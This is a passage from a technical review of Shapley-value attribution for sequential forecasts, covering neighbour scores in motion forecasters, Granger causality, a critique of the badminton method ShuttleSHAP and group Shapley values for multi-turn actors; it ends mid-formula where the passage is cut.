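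Other papers favour the conditional version. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, objects that the marginal version runs the model on implausible input combinations absent from its training data, where its output has little practical meaning. *InstaSHAP* (2025) reports that marginal and fixed-reference methods overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistical structure. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard but acknowledges that the conditional distribution is usually unknown, so analysts have to estimate it.

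That difficulty is severe for shared histories because long histories are nearly always unique. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value in a record is unique in the data, the conditional method gives all inputs the same score. The only matching example is the record itself, so whichever input comes first receives the entire difference. If no other game contains A's exact moves, and none contains B's, either player's moves are enough to identify the game, and each player receives half the credit whatever the model does. Smoothing helps, but the amount of smoothing then affects the scores. In Sundararajan and Najmi's test, a linear model of diabetes progression ignored seven of its ten inputs, but the conditional method still gave those seven nonzero scores.

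The causal argument seems decisive when the question is how much the model relies on an actor, since an actor whose turns the model ignores should score zero. The conditional version is suited to finding out how much one could learn about the forecast from B's turns alone. The objection about implausible histories still applies, and it matters more for a rally or a board game than for a table of loan applicants.

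*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes another option, which sets some inputs and lets the missing ones respond according to the causal structure of the data. In a rally, A's later strokes would then respond to a change in B's earlier ones. This requires a model of how the players behave, or the players themselves, whereas the marginal version needs only the forecaster and recorded turns.

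### Neighbours in a motion forecaster

Makansi and colleagues applied these ideas to models that forecast where a pedestrian, car or player will move next. The input is the past path of the target, whose future the model predicts, and the past paths of its neighbours. Most such models at the time had one part that summarised each agent's past, another that summarised the target's relation to each neighbour, and a third that turned both into a forecast. Developers credited the way these models handled interaction for some of their success, and Makansi and colleagues tested that claim.

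Like Wang and colleagues, they attributed the forecasting error instead of the forecast, so their scores measure gains in accuracy. For models that output probabilities, they used the negative log-likelihood as the error, which is large when the model assigned a low probability to the true path.

They used two kinds of reference. For the target's own past, the reference was a path that stays in one place. Neighbours were left out altogether, which the models' structure made easy. In a typical design, the forecast for target i uses the average

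$$\bar E^{i}=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}A^{ij}E^{ij}}{\sum_{j\ne i}A^{ij}}$$

where E^{ij} summarises the relation to neighbour j, and A^{ij} is 1 if the model's interaction graph has an edge between the two and 0 if not. Setting A^{ij} to 0 cuts the edge. The neighbour disappears from both the sum and the count, so no placeholder is needed.

Using different references for the target and its neighbours affects the comparison between them. A motionless past badly misrepresents someone who is walking, so the true past will score highly for almost any moving target. Leaving out a neighbour is much less misleading, so part of the gap between the target's score and its neighbours' scores comes from the references.

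Averaging over neighbours would be another problem, because the neighbours differ from scene to scene and few of them matter. If one of ten neighbours scores 0.5 and the others zero, the mean is only 0.05. Makansi and colleagues took the highest-scoring neighbour in each scene and averaged that score over scenes:

$$\phi_{\mathcal T}=E\Bigl[\max_{j\in\mathcal T}\phi(x_j)\Bigr]$$

Here 𝒯 is the set of neighbours in a scene, and the result is called the social interaction score. It can detect a single important neighbour, but it does not reflect neighbours that make the forecast worse. It also favours large groups, because the highest of ten neighbours' scores would nearly always be positive even if all ten were pure noise around zero.

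For the random-neighbour check, Makansi and colleagues added an agent from another scene, or from another time in the same scene. This agent has no connection to the target, so it should score about zero. They note that pedestrians can be an exception, because they may have to avoid a random agent that appears close by. The check favours the real neighbours because it compares the best of several with one random agent. If the best real neighbour still scores no higher, that is strong evidence that the model does not use the real neighbours.

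The study covered three models published in 2020, Social-STGCNN, PECNet and Trajectron++, as well as Trajectron++Edge, a variant of Trajectron++ that the researchers built. Trajectron++ merged all neighbours of one type, such as all pedestrians, before relating them to the target. Trajectron++Edge had a separate edge for each neighbour and a deeper network for summarising the past.

Three of the data sets were standard benchmarks. ETH-UCY contains 1,536 pedestrians in five scenes, and the Stanford Drone Dataset (SDD) contains more than 11,000 pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles on a campus. nuScenes contains more than 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. The fourth data set, SportVU, tracks the ten players and the ball in professional basketball games.

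On the three benchmarks, the target's own past scored highest, the social interaction score was close to zero, and random neighbours scored almost the same as real ones. In basketball, the best real neighbour scored clearly higher than a random one. The researchers also removed all neighbours at once and measured min-ADE. Each model proposes several future paths, and min-ADE is the average distance between the true path and the closest proposal. Each cell gives the error with neighbours and then without them:

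| Model | ETH-UCY | SDD | nuScenes | SportVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | 0.45 → 0.45 | – | – | – |
| PECNet | – | 9.29 → 9.28 | – | 7.95 → 9.78 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.30 → 0.31 | 1.35 → 1.35 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 4.86 → 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | 0.30 → 0.30 | 1.39 → 1.39 | 0.26 → 0.26 | 4.78 → 7.49 |

PECNet's errors on SDD are in pixels and the others are in metres, so only the relative changes are comparable. On the basketball data, removing the other players and the ball raised Trajectron++'s error by 36% and the variant's by 57%. The same design therefore used neighbours in this data set but not in the other.

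To check whether the models had missed something useful in the benchmarks, Makansi and colleagues retrained Trajectron++ on ETH-UCY without any neighbours. Its average error was still 0.30, so the original had gained nothing from them. They suggest that interaction is rare in these data and that a simple linear filter predicts most pedestrians well. Pedestrians mostly head for their destinations and interact only to avoid obstacles and collisions, while basketball players constantly respond to one another.

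The scores were also informative about single moments. In one counter-attack, three players and the ball helped the model predict the target's run, while the target's own past contributed little. Another player, who ran the opposite way, had a negative score.

### Whether later forecasters use other agents

Later studies found that motion forecasters do use other agents, though not always the right ones. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (*Causal Agents*, 2022) asked five people per scene to mark every road user that might influence a self-driving car. They treated an agent as relevant if any of the five marked it, and only 13% of agents counted as relevant on average. The researchers then deleted all the irrelevant agents, which should not have changed a good forecast of the car's path.

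For the model MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, but the error in a single example typically changed by 0.141 metres, or 38% of the original average error. The average changed less because the forecast improved in some examples and got worse in others. Across the models tested, the typical change ranged from 25% to 38% of the original error. Even deleting the relevant agents improved the forecast in 42.7% of examples. An unchanged average, like those in the table above, is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores neighbouring agents. Makansi and colleagues' comparison with random neighbours is stronger evidence, though it too averages over scenes.

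Roelofs and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that scenes with few agents may have been rare in training, so an emptied scene is an unusual reference. They found that deleting more irrelevant agents disturbed the forecasts more. Another possibility is that the models inferred the shape of the road from parked cars instead of taking it from the map. A parked car can then affect the forecast even though it has no influence on the driver.

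Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, computed Shapley values for individual agents in more recent models. They again attributed the error, and then ran each model with all surrounding agents, with only those that had helped, and with none. The min-ADE figures were:

| Model | Data | All agents | Helpful agents only | No agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
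| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | Waymo | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

Removing all the neighbours raised the later models' error by 6% to 8% on nuScenes, where it had not raised Trajectron++'s error, and by 24% to 28% on Waymo's driving data. So the finding that forecasting models do not use information about neighbours applies to the 2020 models on those benchmarks but not to these later ones.

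Jost and colleagues write that the helpful and harmful influences nearly cancel, but their figures support this only for some models. In QEANet, the helpful agents reduced the error by 0.155 and the rest added back 0.092, more than half of the gain. In MTR, the helpful agents reduced the error by 0.198 and the rest added back only 0.005. The middle column also somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers used the true outcome to decide which agents had helped. Still, harmful neighbours clearly exist, and a score based on the best neighbour would miss them.

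They also trained QEANet five times from different random starting points. The same agents consistently helped a given trained copy, but which agents helped differed between copies about as much as chance would predict. An agent's score can thus be stable for one trained network and still be a poor guide to the traffic, or even to another network with the same design.

### Granger causality and near-zero scores

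Scores based on accuracy resemble an older idea from economics. In 1969 Clive Granger proposed that one time series causes another if its past improves predictions of the other's future. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, state the condition for a series X to Granger-cause Y in terms of the variance that remains after the best prediction:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_{t+1}\mid X_{\le t},Y_{\le t},Z_{\le t})<\mathrm{Var}(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_{\le t},Z_{\le t})$$

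Z stands for any other series in the system. The past of X must add information that the past of Y and Z does not already provide. In practice, an analyst fits one model with X and another without it, and tests whether the first fits better.

The scores of Makansi and colleagues differ from this in two ways. They remove inputs from a single trained model instead of fitting a new one, and they average over coalitions of the other inputs instead of always keeping all of them. The authors therefore call the relationship loose, and they list three assumptions under which better prediction implies causal influence:

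- Every influence takes at least one time step. If two players react within the same recorded step, the past alone will not show it. Butler and colleagues note that apparent instantaneous effects are often a sign of measurements taken too far apart.
- No unrecorded factor drives two of the series. A traffic light that turns green can set off one car slightly before another. If the data omit the light, the first car seems to cause the second to move. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) calls this assumption the "critical bridge" between predictive and structural causality.
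- The prediction uses all the information in the past. A trained network may fall well short of this.

The last assumption is why a near-zero score does not rule out a real influence, as Wang and colleagues warned. If we already know that the influence exists, such a score shows that the model has failed.

Makansi and colleagues are more confident about positive scores, which they think suggest a causal influence if the first two assumptions hold. Caution is warranted here too, because Jost and colleagues later found that agents whom human labellers had judged irrelevant scored as helpful about as often as expected by chance.

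### Excluding an input or randomizing it

A near-zero score can also occur when the prediction is perfect. Suppose A and B each choose their first move, 0 or 1, at random and then always copy the other's previous move. A's next move copies B's last move, which copied A's move before that. A's own past therefore predicts A's next move perfectly, and adding B's past does not improve the prediction. By Granger's test, B has no influence on A, although B's moves fully determine A's.

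Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, use this example, which they credit to earlier work, to distinguish ignoring a link from cutting it. To ignore the link from X to Y is to predict Y from its other causes Z, which may carry the same information. To cut it is to leave the mechanism behind Y in place and feed it random values of X, drawn from X's usual distribution. They measure the strength of the link by how far this changes the distribution of Y:

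$$\mathfrak C_{X\to Y}=\sum_{x,y,z}P(x,y,z)\,\log_2\frac{P(y\mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'}P(y\mid x',z)\,P(x')}$$

In the copying game, the numerator is 1 because B's move determines A's. The denominator is one half because a random B would lead A to make that move half the time. The strength is therefore log₂ 2, or one bit, whereas the predictive measure gives zero. On this argument, exclusion can detect an influence but is a poor way to measure its size. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) adds that the strength of a link is not an attribution, meaning a division of the outcome among its causes.

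Randomizing an input of a trained forecaster measures how much the forecaster relies on that input, which is not enough to determine an actor's effect. In the copying game, one forecaster might read B's last move and another A's move two steps back, and both would predict perfectly. Random values for B's moves would ruin the first forecaster's predictions and leave the second's unchanged. B would therefore score highly with the first and zero with the second, although B's influence on A is the same in both cases.

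Critics of randomization object that it creates histories unlike those the model learned from. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) raises this objection to shuffling one input independently of the others. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also call such methods flawed. They propose replacements that restrict the shuffling or respect the dependence between inputs. In the copying game, B's last move always matches A's move before it. Random moves by B would break that rule half the time, and the training data doesn't determine what a forecaster should then predict.

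How much it matters whether an actor is removed or replaced depends on how tightly the actors' turns are linked. Makansi and colleagues tested Trajectron++Edge on basketball both by removing a player and by substituting random players from other games, and reached the same conclusions. A player from another game probably still makes a believable scene, but a random move in Othello often would not because it may be illegal.

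Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues assume that the mechanism is known even for combinations that never occur, and acknowledge that observational data cannot supply this knowledge. In the copying game, no record of past play shows what A would do if B stopped copying. To find out, someone has to change B's moves and let A respond.

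## A player's strokes and a player's identity: the ShuttleSHAP method

ShuttleSHAP explains forecasts of sequences in which two players take turns. Wang and colleagues published it in December 2023 and present it as the first method of its kind. It gives one score to the past strokes of a rally and another to the players. Wang and colleagues concluded from these scores that badminton forecasts depend mainly on who is playing and very little on the opening strokes. But the player score comes from changing a player's strokes and name together, so it cannot show which of the two the model uses.

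### The forecasting task and the two models

The models predict every remaining stroke of a rally from its first two, four or eight strokes and the players' names. The data cover 75 singles matches played between 2018 and 2021 by 31 leading men and women, with 4,325 rallies of about ten strokes each. The models were trained on the first 80% of the rallies in each match and tested on the rest, so the training data include earlier rallies between the same two players in the same match.

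*ShuttleNet* (Wang, Shuai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first of the two models that ShuttleSHAP explains. (Wei-Yao Wang is the lead author of both papers.) ShuttleNet represents each stroke by its shot type and landing point, and adds a vector of 32 numbers that it learns during training for each player. A rally encoder reads all the strokes in order and produces one summary, while a player encoder reads the odd and even strokes separately and produces a summary for each player. Another component sets the relative weights of the three summaries. Before each prediction, the model also adds the vector of the player who is about to hit.

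The second model, TF, is a general sequence model originally used to forecast pedestrians' paths, and it has no player encoder. It still receives the players' names, because Wang, Shuai and colleagues gave all their comparison models the same input and prediction layers. Both models therefore receive the names but process them differently.

Wang and colleagues use "style" to mean the vector that the model has learned for a player. *How good was my shot?* (2026) examined similar vectors for table tennis players and found that simple linear classifiers could predict sex, handedness and height from them, but not age, though each test used only 6 to 30 players. The model learns a player's vector from behaviour in the training rallies, so "identity" here means a record of what the player did outside the current history.

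### What the method replaces

ShuttleSHAP divides a forecasting error that has one part for shot type and another for location. The shot-type part is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual shot. Useful inputs reduce the error, so the Shapley formula as printed would give them negative scores. Wang and colleagues interpret positive scores as helpful, which requires reversing the sign.

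The reference is a defensive shot to the middle of the half-court, a reply that players can make to most strokes. The serve stays as recorded, because the rules restrict where it can land and it cannot be a defensive shot. Wang and colleagues did not try random strokes, so their results rest on a single reference. Their reason for not trying random strokes is an argument by Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, although that argument recommends randomising inputs over leaving them out.

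For the past-stroke score, they replace every given stroke after the serve and keep the names. For the player score, they replace one player's strokes and also put the other player's name on them. In their description, the replaced player becomes "a static serving machine" that plays against itself. In a ten-stroke rally with four given strokes, in which A serves, the changes are:

| Score | Given strokes replaced | Later strokes replaced | Names changed |
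|---|---|---|---|
| Past strokes | 2, 3, 4 | None | None |
| Player A | 3 | 5, 7, 9 | A becomes B on these strokes |
| Player B | 2, 4 | 6, 8, 10 | B becomes A on these strokes |

The player replacement continues to the end of the rally, well beyond the strokes that the model receives. This problem is worse when the model receives only two strokes, because A's first replaceable stroke is the third, which the model is supposed to predict. A's score therefore cannot depend on anything A did in the given history.

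The equations replace both the later strokes and the players' names, but the paper does not specify whether the error is still measured against the original strokes. During testing, the model uses its own predictions as input for later ones, so it needs no recorded strokes beyond the given ones, but it does need to know who hits next. If only the names change, the score measures how much false names harm the forecast. If the recorded strokes change too, the error compares the forecast with defensive shots that nobody played, so the change in error is no longer a contribution to the original forecast.

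The paper includes a promise to release the code, which would settle the matter. *coachai-projects* on ecosyste.ms, a copy of the research group's repository page, lists ShuttleSHAP as a publication but not among the nine projects it describes.

On either reading, the two scores are hard to compare because only the player score involves changes to names and to the later part of the rally. The player score could be larger simply because the method changes more to compute it. The altered rally is also unlike anything in training, where no player faces himself or herself.

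### One player at a time

The paper presents the Shapley formula, but its equations for players A and B replace only one player at a time, never both. This resembles leave-one-out, which can miss an influence when one input can substitute for another.

An experiment in the ShuttleNet paper shows how large the difference can be. Wang, Shuai and colleagues retrained the model without one or both of the player summaries and measured its shot-type error with eight given strokes:

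| Player summaries in the model | Shot-type error |
|---|---|
| Both | 1.980 |
| B's only | 1.990 |
| A's only | 1.985 |
| Neither | 2.417 |

Removing only A's summary worsens performance by 0.010 and removing only B's worsens it by 0.005, which would make both look almost worthless. Removing both worsens it by 0.437. Averaged over the two orders of removal, A's Shapley value is 0.221 and B's is 0.216. Some of the 0.437 may come from also removing the component that combines the summaries. These figures also describe four separately trained networks, whereas ShuttleSHAP explains a single trained one.

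For the published scores, Wang and colleagues average the scores of A and B, assuming that a player's own style and the opponent's matter equally, and then average over strokes and rallies. The overall results therefore can't show whether a forecast depends more on the mover or on the opponent, although the method could. As printed, the formula for past strokes averages over the predicted strokes instead of the given ones, so it doesn't show which given stroke mattered.

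### Retraining without players or past strokes

In both models, the player scores were higher than the past-stroke scores for shot type and for location. ShuttleNet's past-stroke scores were lower than TF's, and its player scores rose when it received fewer strokes. To check these findings, Wang and colleagues retrained both models on altered data. For "no player", they applied the player replacement to the training rallies, one player at a time, and averaged the two results. For "no past", they replaced the given strokes after the serve. Location error in the table is the mean squared error:

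| Model, strokes given | Shot type: original | No player | No past | Location: original | No player | No past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF, 8 | 2.440 | 1.995 | 2.481 | 1.713 | 2.825 | 1.687 |
| TF, 4 | 2.439 | 1.983 | 2.450 | 1.679 | 2.712 | 1.636 |
| TF, 2 | 2.493 | 1.987 | 2.427 | 1.710 | 2.833 | 1.702 |
| ShuttleNet, 8 | 1.985 | 2.000 | 1.992 | 1.595 | 2.778 | 1.595 |
| ShuttleNet, 4 | 2.057 | 1.982 | 2.070 | 1.610 | 2.755 | 1.583 |
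| ShuttleNet, 2 | 2.111 | 1.986 | 2.125 | 1.614 | 2.451 | 1.622 |

The reported mean absolute error for location rose by 0.40 to 0.49 without the player and changed by no more than 0.013 without the past strokes.

Three of the differences the paper prints for ShuttleNet with eight given strokes do not match the errors they come from. The increases in location error without the player should be 1.1827 (squared) and 0.4847 (absolute), but the paper repeats TF's figures of 1.1123 and 0.4733. The increase in shot-type error without past strokes should be 0.0070, not 0.0007. These mistakes do not affect the conclusions.

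Wang and colleagues take the large changes in the "no player" columns as evidence that style matters, but the rise in location error has a simpler explanation. In the altered training data, every stroke by one player after the serve lands at the same point in mid-court. A model that learns this pattern will do badly on real strokes to the corners, even if it never used the players' names. The paper mentions altering only the training set, so the test rallies presumably still contained strokes to the corners.

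The fall in TF's shot-type error from 2.44 to 2.00 is more surprising. Wang and colleagues suggest that ignoring style could improve shot-type forecasts, but TF's original error was very high. Assuming natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure, giving each of the ten shot types a 10% chance produces an error of ln 10, or about 2.30. Two of the types are serves, which cannot occur later in a rally, and equal chances for the other eight give ln 8, or about 2.08. TF originally did worse than both of these uninformed forecasts, so it must often have given the actual shot a very low probability.

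Forecasting a whole rally makes such mistakes more likely, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. Cai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Shots to Rallies to Sets*, measured this effect in a table tennis model, which correctly predicted the type of the next shot 51% of the time, the second shot 31% of the time and the third 26%.

After retraining without players, all six shot-type errors are between 1.98 and 2.00, regardless of the model and the number of strokes it is given. This suggests that the altered data led both models to make similarly cautious forecasts. If so, the improvement in TF is not evidence that player information had made its predictions worse.

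### How little the past strokes matter

The changes in the "no past" columns are small. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither model uses past strokes much, though TF uses them more, but the differences are too small to support that comparison between models. The 2021 paper reported shot-type errors of 2.384, 2.388 and 2.424 for TF on the same data, which are 0.05 to 0.07 lower than the original errors in the table. Removing the past strokes changed TF's error by between 0.01 and 0.07, so the effect is no larger than the gap between two reports of the same experiment. Removing them even slightly lowered TF's location error in all three cases.

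"Past strokes" here also covers only the strokes given at the start, but a reply probably depends most on the stroke just before it. In a ten-stroke rally with two given strokes, only the first of the eight predicted strokes directly follows a given one. The retraining also left much of the information about previous strokes in place, because during training ShuttleNet receives the actual previous stroke at each prediction step, and the "no past" data still contained the real strokes after the given ones. The model could still learn that a smash usually draws a defensive reply.

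Wang and colleagues cite research in which expert players respond to the immediate situation rather than to distant strokes. That would explain a small effect of the opening strokes, but it doesn't show that style matters more than the stroke a player is replying to.

The ShuttleNet paper's experiment suggests almost the opposite about what the players contribute. Removing both player summaries raised the shot-type error by 0.44 but the location error by only 0.067, from 1.586 to 1.653. With the altered training data, ShuttleNet's shot-type error never changed by more than 0.13, while its location error rose by between 0.84 and 1.18. Removing the summaries left every stroke and name available to the rally encoder, whereas altering the data overwrote a player's strokes and names. Neither experiment isolates the effect of knowing who is playing.

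### Style as a common cause

Wang and colleagues explain their results with a causal graph in which past strokes influence future strokes and the players' styles influence both. Style is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes the two correlate beyond the effect of past strokes on future ones.

Suppose one player smashes on 80% of strokes and another on 20%, and neither player's choice depends on earlier strokes. A model that doesn't know which of them is playing should start at 50%. If it then sees the player smash once, it should forecast another smash with a probability of

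$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$$

The first smash is evidence of who is playing, even though it did not cause the second. A model given the player's name would forecast 80% or 20% depending on the player, whatever the earlier stroke was, so that stroke would score zero. This supports part of Wang and colleagues' explanation, that a model may need past strokes less because the name already provides the same information.

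They also argue that ShuttleNet's design cuts the link from style to past strokes, while TF learns a spurious relationship that makes its forecasts worse. Cutting that link would require choosing the players' strokes without regard to their styles, for example by giving them random instructions. But ShuttleNet learned from ordinary matches, and its player encoder reads each player's strokes together with the name. An analyst can also correct for a confounder by holding it constant, here by comparing strokes by the same player. But TF receives the names too, so it could learn to make the same correction.

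Confounding also doesn't necessarily make a forecast less accurate. In the example, 68% is the right forecast in an ordinary match for a model that doesn't know who is playing. That forecast would be wrong if a coach had ordered the first smash, because the smash would then not be evidence about the player, and the probability would stay at 50%. Wang and colleagues tested both models on ordinary matches, so confounding alone cannot explain why TF did worse. Their graph also combines both players' styles into a single variable, so A's influence cannot be distinguished from B's.

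Wang and colleagues' example of a single rally has the same difficulty. The player on the left lobbed on the third stroke, and the player on the right smashed on the fourth. Wang and colleagues conclude from ShuttleNet's scores and these two strokes that the left player is more passive and the right player more aggressive. Both strokes were in the model's input, so it could have used them without any information about either player's habits.

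ShuttleSHAP also reports that player influence mattered little for the type of the seventh stroke, because the player had no choice but to play a defensive shot to mid-court. But that shot is also the reference stroke, so replacing it would change only the player's name. This could explain the low score even if the player had other options.

### A two-by-two test

To separate strokes from identity, one can change each of them with and without the other. Suppose a model has the following forecasting errors when we change A's strokes, A's name, or both:

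| | Real name | Another name |
|---|---|---|
| **Real strokes** | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| **Reference strokes** | 2.1 | 2.9 |

ShuttleSHAP changes both the player's strokes and the player's name, which raises the error by 0.9. To divide this total, we treat the strokes and the name as two inputs and compute their Shapley values. Replacing the strokes raises the error by 0.1 when the name is real and by 0.3 when it is changed, so the strokes' share is the average, 0.2. Changing the name raises the error by 0.6 with the real strokes and by 0.8 with the reference strokes, so identity's share is 0.7.

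For another model, the errors might be 2.0 with A's real strokes and name, 2.7 with reference strokes, 2.2 with another name, and 2.9 with both changes. The total increase is again 0.9, but strokes now account for 0.7 of it and identity for 0.2. ShuttleSHAP would give A the same score in both cases, although the first model relies mainly on A's identity and the second on A's strokes in this rally.

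In the first model, the strokes also matter more when the name is wrong, as one would expect if the strokes and the name carry some of the same information. Changing only one at a time would give 0.1 and 0.6, which add up to 0.2 less than the total.

The test requires some changes to ShuttleSHAP's procedure. Only A's given strokes should change, and the forecast's error should always be measured against the strokes the players actually hit. The substitute name should belong to a third player, so that B does not appear on both sides of the net. Averaging over several such players would be better still. They should come from the same event, since the name of a men's singles player in a women's match would be another combination absent from the model's training data.

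The model also uses A's name in two places, to label A's past strokes and to identify the next hitter. Changing the name separately in each place would show how the model uses it. If the forecast changes only when the next hitter's name changes, the model is using A's identity to predict A's next stroke, but not to interpret A's past strokes. For both players, there are two names and two sets of strokes, each either changed or left alone, which makes 16 combinations, few enough to compute exactly.

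The distinction matters to a coach because A could choose different strokes next time. A large share for strokes means the model's forecasts depend on the choices A made in this rally, while a large share for identity means they depend on what the model learned about A from other rallies. Neither share shows what would happen if A played differently.

### Later work

Later papers on badminton have cited ShuttleSHAP without testing it. In *Bridging the Gap*, Baek and Yun (2025) repeat the finding that player styles influence predictions more than past strokes do. In *DShuttleNet*, Jhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 conference version as work on explaining AI predictions. *Offline Imitation of Badminton Player Behavior via Experiential Contexts and Brownian Motion* (2024), which shares two authors with ShuttleSHAP, describes ShuttleNet as a model that relies on "historical rally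 data". This description fits poorly with the claim that past strokes hardly matter, though it is made in passing and is not an experimental result.

Cai and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their model learns a style vector for each player, and one component swaps the two players' vectors at every step so that the hitter always comes first. When they retrained the table tennis version without that component, its average F1 score (an accuracy measure for which higher is better) rose slightly, from 0.5315 to 0.5330, which is within the variation between training runs. The model therefore performed about as well without this explicit way of tracking relative roles. But the names of the player and opponent remained in the input, so the result does not show how much identity matters.

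They also adapted ShuttleNet to table tennis, where it scored 0.396, compared with 0.515 for a simple recurrent network that reads only the current rally. The adapted version predicted just the next shot, so the comparison doesn't directly test the original. Still, it suggests that separate player encoders don't guarantee better forecasts, and that findings about what ShuttleNet uses may not apply to other models.

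Doubles would require a different rule for replacing players. ShuttleSHAP gives a removed player's strokes to "the other player", but in doubles there are three others. Reassigning a stroke to the player's partner would keep it on the correct side of the net, while reassigning it to an opponent would also change which team hit it. As Baek and Yun point out, either partner may return the shuttle, so the order of strokes does not determine who hits next. The data set of Jhang and colleagues covers 54,141 strokes from 58 doubles matches, with the positions of all four players.

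## From scores for turns to a score for an actor

Most attribution tools return a score for each turn, or even each word. To get a score for a player or a speaker, an analyst can add up the scores of that actor's turns. Alternatively, the analyst can treat the actor as a single input, with its turns either all kept or all replaced by references, and compute one Shapley value for it. Even with the same model and references, the two methods can give very different results.

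### Repeated turns and split turns

Suppose an assistant recommends a flight only if a tool has returned a price and the user has given a travel date. The user is actor A and the tool is actor B. The target is 1 if the assistant makes a recommendation and 0 if it doesn't. In one version of the chat, A states the full date twice, so either turn is enough. In another, A gives the day in one message and the month in the next, so the assistant needs both. For each order in which the three turns can arrive, the table shows which turn raises the target from 0 to 1:

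| Order of arrival | Either of A's turns is enough | Both of A's turns are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, B | B | B |
| A₁, B, A₂ | B | A₂ |
| A₂, A₁, B | B | B |
| A₂, B, A₁ | B | A₁ |
| B, A₁, A₂ | A₁ | A₂ |
| B, A₂, A₁ | A₂ | A₁ |

When A repeats the date, each of A's turns scores 1/6 and B's turn scores 2/3, as in Shapley's glove market, so A's summed score is 1/3. When A splits the date, every turn scores 1/3 and A's sum is 2/3. If A's turns are treated as a single unit, there are only two orders, and whichever actor comes second completes the recommendation, so A and B each score 1/2 in both versions.

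The gap widens as A takes more turns. If A repeats the date k times, B gets the credit unless it arrives first, which happens in one of every k + 1 orders, so A's summed score is 1/(k+1). If all k of A's turns are necessary, the last turn to arrive gets the credit, and it is one of A's with probability k/(k+1). A user with nine turns would score 0.1 for repeating the date and 0.9 for splitting it across them, although the assistant depends on the user's information equally in both cases.

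In these examples, redundancy shrinks a talkative actor's summed score and complementarity inflates it. Summing assumes A could have contributed each turn without the others. The single-unit score compares A's full participation with none, so it is usually the better measure of how much A contributed.

### Where the difference comes from

Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, compare ways of scoring groups with the help of Harsanyi dividends. The dividend of a set of turns T is what the set produces beyond the dividends of its smaller subsets:

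$$\Delta(T)=v(T)-\sum_{R\subsetneq T}\Delta(R)$$

Here an empty history has a value of zero. When A repeats the date, the pair A₁ and B has a dividend of 1, and so does the pair A₂ and B. All three turns together still have a value of only 1, so their dividend is 1 − 2 = −1. When A splits the date, the only nonzero dividend is +1, for all three turns together.

The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the turns in the set. If A wrote q of the t turns in T, A's summed share is q/t. If A's turns become one player and all other turns stay separate, A's share is 1/(t−q+1). The difference is

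$$\frac{q}{t}-\frac{1}{t-q+1}=\frac{(q-1)(t-q)}{t\,(t-q+1)}$$

which is never negative. It is zero if A wrote only one of the turns in T, or all of them. The two scores can therefore differ only where two or more of A's turns interact with someone else's turn. A positive dividend for such a set pushes the sum above the single-unit score, and a negative one pushes it below.

Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, reach a similar result for groups of features. Interactions between two features cancel out of the difference, but some interactions among three or more remain. They suggest using the remainder to measure these higher-order interactions between groups. This measure is incomplete because positive and negative terms can offset each other. An interaction among one turn from each of three actors also leaves no remainder,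 since each actor gets a third of it either way.

Redundancy between an actor's turns doesn't by itself determine whether the sum of their scores is larger than the actor's score as a single unit. Suppose A has two turns, and either one raises a forecast by 1. Adding the other has no further effect unless B has asked for confirmation, in which case it raises the forecast by another 1. B's request has no effect on its own. A's two turns together never raise the forecast by more than the sum of their separate effects, yet their scores sum to 5/3, while A's score as a single unit is 3/2.

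Game theorists have studied this as the question of whether players gain by merging. Flores, Molina and Tejada (2014), in *The Shapley Group Value*, report a result by Segal (2003) for two players. The players' complementarity is the value they add jointly minus the sum of the values each adds alone. Merging raises their combined score if outsiders reduce this complementarity, and lowers the score if outsiders increase it. In the flight example, A's two turns have zero complementarity without the price. The price changes this to −1 when A repeats the date and to +1 when A splits it. In the confirmation example, B's request raises the complementarity of A's turns from −1 to 0, so merging lowers A's score even though the turns are redundant.

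In a network analysis by Flores and colleagues, redundancy also occurs with a lower merged score. They scored members of the group behind the Bali bombing by how much each helped to form connected cells whose members had little contact with one another, since frequent or long contact makes a cell easier to discover. The first- and third-ranked members scored 0.358 and 0.032 separately, but 0.350 as a pair. The first-ranked member already had all of the other's direct contacts.

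### Merging one actor or all of them

Flores and colleagues merge one group and leave everyone outside it as individuals. This suits a decision-maker choosing the best group of a given size, but it is a poor way to divide a prediction among actors. Suppose a prediction needs all three of A's turns and both of B's. Merging only A's turns gives A a score of 1/3, and merging only B's turns gives B a score of 1/4. These scores come from two different games and add up to 7/12, so 5/12 of the prediction is assigned to neither actor. If each actor's turns are merged into a single unit in the same game, each actor scores 1/2.

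Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, take this second approach, with a Shapley formula whose players are all groups:

$$\phi_{A}=\sum_{\mathcal T\subseteq\mathcal G\setminus\{A\}}\frac{|\mathcal T|!\,(G-|\mathcal T|-1)!}{G!}\,\bigl[v(\mathcal T\cup\{A\})-v(\mathcal T)\bigr]$$

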